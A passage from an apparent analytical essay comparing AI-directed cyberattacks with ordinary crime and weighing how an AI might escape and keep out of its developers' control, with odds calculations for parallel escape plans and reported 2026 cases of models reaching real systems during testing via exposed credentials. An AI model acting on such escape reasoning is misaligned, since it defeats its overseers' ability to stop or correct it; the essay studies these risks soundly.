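Tailoring an attack in this way counts as adjusting under the four labels. Mass attackers did little of it because it took too much of their time. Even without improvising, an AI could therefore do more harm than the people whose methods it copies, because it could tailor its attacks to each victim.

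Zugec thinks errors matter more to attackers than Carlini and colleagues do. Carlini and colleagues say that if 10 per cent of attempts fail because the model imagined a flaw, the attacker loses only 10 per cent of the value. Zugec says that a ransomware program that goes wrong even 5 per cent of the time would ruin the business. They can both be right, because a failed break-in has little effect on the next one, while victims who pay and don't get their files back discourage others from paying. That doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants to destroy data, as with NotPetya.

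Zugec adds that a large number of attempts can expose an attacker, but concedes that this happens only if someone is watching for them. The NCSC also found the AI-directed attacks of autumn 2026 easy to detect, although it warned that future tools might be stealthier.

### Crime and loss of control

In AI safety, loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can no longer stop or correct it. Some people worry about this more than about criminals with AI tools. Ordinary crime is a much weaker precedent for loss of control than for criminal use of AI.

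A burglar who fails can go to another street, where nobody knows about the attempt. An AI trying to escape its developer's control would face the same opponents each time, and they would probably respond to its first serious failure by shutting it down or restricting it. A commenter on King's post suggests that an AI could try a dozen stupid plans in parallel, since only one has to work. If each plan had an independent 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 72 per cent. But if the AI had to try them one at a time and was shut down after the first failure, its chance would be only 10 per cent. Plans made by the same system would also tend to share mistakes, so their chances of working would not be independent.

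The AI would also have to keep succeeding. Suppose it met one new obstacle a day for a year. If it overcame 99 per cent of them, it would have a 2.6 per cent chance of lasting the year, and if it overcame 99.9 per cent, a 69 per cent chance. Its chances would be lower if opponents knew about it, because they would make the obstacles harder, so the insurgents in Iraq, who fell behind after the surge, are a closer parallel than burglars.

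Escaping a test environment may be easier for an AI model than staying out. During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems while their developers or others were testing them, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. These incidents show that a model can leave a test environment by routine methods, but they are weak evidence about whether it could stay out once people were looking for it. That would depend on its ability to avoid detection, and Irregular found almost no improvement in this ability between two generations of OpenAI's models.

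People do not always respond well to attacks, as the one on Ireland's health service showed. Some attacks also do their damage before anyone can respond. NotPetya disabled Maersk's network within hours and did not need to keep control of it. The record of routine attacks is a reasonable guide to an AI that did damage in that way. But an AI that needed to keep control of computers or money for months, while people tried to take them back, would have to handle surprises far better than a worm or a ransomware affiliate with a manual.
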